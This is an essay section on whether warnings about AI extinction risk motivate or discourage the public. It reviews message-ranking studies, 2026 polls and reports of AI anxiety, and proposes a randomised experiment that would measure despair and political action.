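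Other campaigners have concluded that they should talk about extinction much less. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that people avoid thinking about death and can't relate an AI takeover to anything in their own lives. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on six subjects with 1,063 Americans. Each person completed 15 rounds, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about extinction did worst.

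The ranking is useful, but it doesn't show that warnings of extinction fail to motivate people. When people choose between messages, one has to come last, and it may still be better than no message. People also don't always act on the message they find most compelling. Trippenbach and colleagues report that people in their focus groups cared deeply about jobs but seldom connected their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A message about jobs could therefore rank first and lead people to sign up for a computing course instead of writing to a legislator. The test also took place before the attack on Hugging Face, which might have changed the ranking.

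### Polls after the September warnings

After Jacob Coxon's resignation, Common Dreams reported on 16 September 2026 that 63% of Americans feared AI could end humanity. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. If everybody answered both questions, at least four in five of the worried people wanted those standards. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. These results suggest that many worried people are not fatalists, who would have little reason to want standards or a slower pace.

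It is hard to say how much of the worry came from warnings. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that concern had risen from 42% to 61% among liberals since 2023, but had gone from 45% to 44% among conservatives. Both groups had lived through the same three years of alarming headlines. Liberals may have found the people giving the warnings more believable, as Engagious's July participants did, or conservatives may have followed Donald Trump, who calls such warnings a hoax. Either way, listeners' politics seem to matter about as much as the message.

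### Anxiety and despair

Some people are distressed about AI. Coleman (2026), in *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat*, quotes a Silicon Valley therapist who now regularly discusses fears about AI with clients, including some outside the technology industry. She said she had "never seen an existential threat like this" in her career. KIRO 7's *Survey* (2026) reports that one in four Americans feel anxious about AI, according to Thriveworks, a company that sells therapy.

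Neither source shows how many people feel hopeless or have stopped doing anything as a result. "AI anxiety" often refers to worries other than extinction, and people can feel helpless about their jobs without having any opinion on superintelligence. *ChatGPT-5 in Secondary Education* (2025) measured AI anxiety in school students with a scale that covers learning to use AI, losing jobs to it and becoming lazy. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025), a research review, cites a report that 41% of American workers worry that AI will make their jobs obsolete. It also describes a proposed condition, "Artificial Intelligence Replacement Dysfunction", whose symptoms include helplessness and feelings of worthlessness.

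Eliezer Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity" post is still the best-known first-hand account of despair by someone who works on AI risk, and he went on to campaign for a treaty. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* describes a more ordinary setback. A new campaigner spent about six hours writing an email to a politician, then met one of the politician's staff, who said that AI policy wasn't the office's job and that no constituent had ever raised the subject. The campaigner left "confused and demoralised" but now helps volunteers write to their own representatives.

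This discouragement came from a bad meeting rather than a frightening forecast. Both writers stayed active, but we can learn little from them about how common giving up is, because people who quit in despair have less reason to publish an essay about it. Researchers could find out by following new volunteers and employees at AI safety groups for several years and asking those who leave why.

### What nobody has measured

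The staff member's remark surprised the campaigner, who knew of surveys in which four-fifths of people were concerned about AI's harms. Even if the staff member was exaggerating, the remark is a reason not to assume that concerned people act on their concern.

Climate researchers have found the same gap between concern and action. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) showed American parents letters from imaginary people of the future. The letters made the parents care more about future generations but had no detectable effect on their donations or support for climate policy.

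Research on AI warnings has barely begun to look at behaviour. Hoes and Gilardi's outcomes included support for a petition on responsible AI development and signing a petition, but the main text of their article gives no results for either. None of the other experiments on AI warnings described here recorded donations, letters to representatives, votes or time spent volunteering. Nor did they test how people respond when told that catastrophe can't be prevented, or whether a warning that catastrophe is likely leads people to believe it can't be prevented. The effects of hearing such warnings for years are also unknown.

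Researchers can measure behaviour. In experiments described in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), people who had a persuasive conversation with an AI were 12.8 percentage points more likely than a control group to sign a real petition. The petitions were on subjects such as democratic reform and nuclear disarmament, but researchers could count signatures on a petition about AI in the same way.

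### An experiment that would test for despair

Researchers could find out whether AI warnings make people give up by randomly assigning them to read one of four articles.

| Group | What people read |
|---|---|
| Control | An article on an unrelated subject, such as the history of canals |
| Warning alone | AI could kill everyone, and here is why some experts expect it to |
| Warning with a request | The same warning, then a description of a bill and how to write to a legislator about it |
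| Hopeless version | The same warning, then an argument that no law, treaty or research would change the outcome |

The hopeless version is essential because fear and futility may have opposite effects. *AI-inferred expressed well-being and collective-action discourse in climate-change campaigns on X* (2026) cites research in which distress can motivate people who have a target and believe they can succeed, but can make people withdraw if they think action is futile. Like Coxon's posts as Forlini saw them, the warning alone makes a frightening claim and gives the reader nothing to do.

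All three warnings should give the same probability of catastrophe, say 65%. Otherwise the hopeless version might discourage people just by making the danger sound larger. The articles should also be equally long, with neutral paragraphs added to the one that contains only the warning. Each should stay on the screen for the same number of minutes, because unequal reading times made the tree-planting results of the 63-country climate experiment hard to interpret.

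Immediately after reading, people would say how likely they thought catastrophe was, whether anything could prevent it and whether they could help. If those who read only the warning were nearly as fatalistic as those who read the hopeless version, critics would be right that people who are told catastrophe is likely conclude that the situation is hopeless.

A week later, everyone would receive the same short, neutral message with a chance to write to a legislator, sign a petition or donate part of their payment for taking part. The researchers would count these actions and check again after three months. They would have to include everyone who ignored the message, since ignoring it might be a sign of despair. If people who had read the hopeless version did less than the control group, the warning would have demobilised them. Comparing the warning alone with the warning that included a request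 would show how much difference a remedy makes.

Such an experiment would have to be large, because few people write to legislators. If 10% of the control group would write, researchers would need about 1,350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 7%. If only 2% would write, they would need about 7,300 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a fall to 1.4%, or more than 29,000 people altogether. They should also recruit some members of campaign groups, since activists are the people Michael Mann expects despair to sideline.

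The hopeless version raises an ethical problem. Reassuring participants immediately afterwards may erase the effect researchers want to measure, but waiting three months leaves some people believing that everyone will die and nothing can be done. Researchers could reduce the harm by presenting the argument as the opinion of a real person who holds it, excluding anyone at risk of severe distress, and offering support throughout.

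A campaign group with a large mailing list could run part of the experiment without this problem. It could send half its subscribers a warning and the other half the same warning with a request, then give everyone the same form a week later and count the letters from each half.
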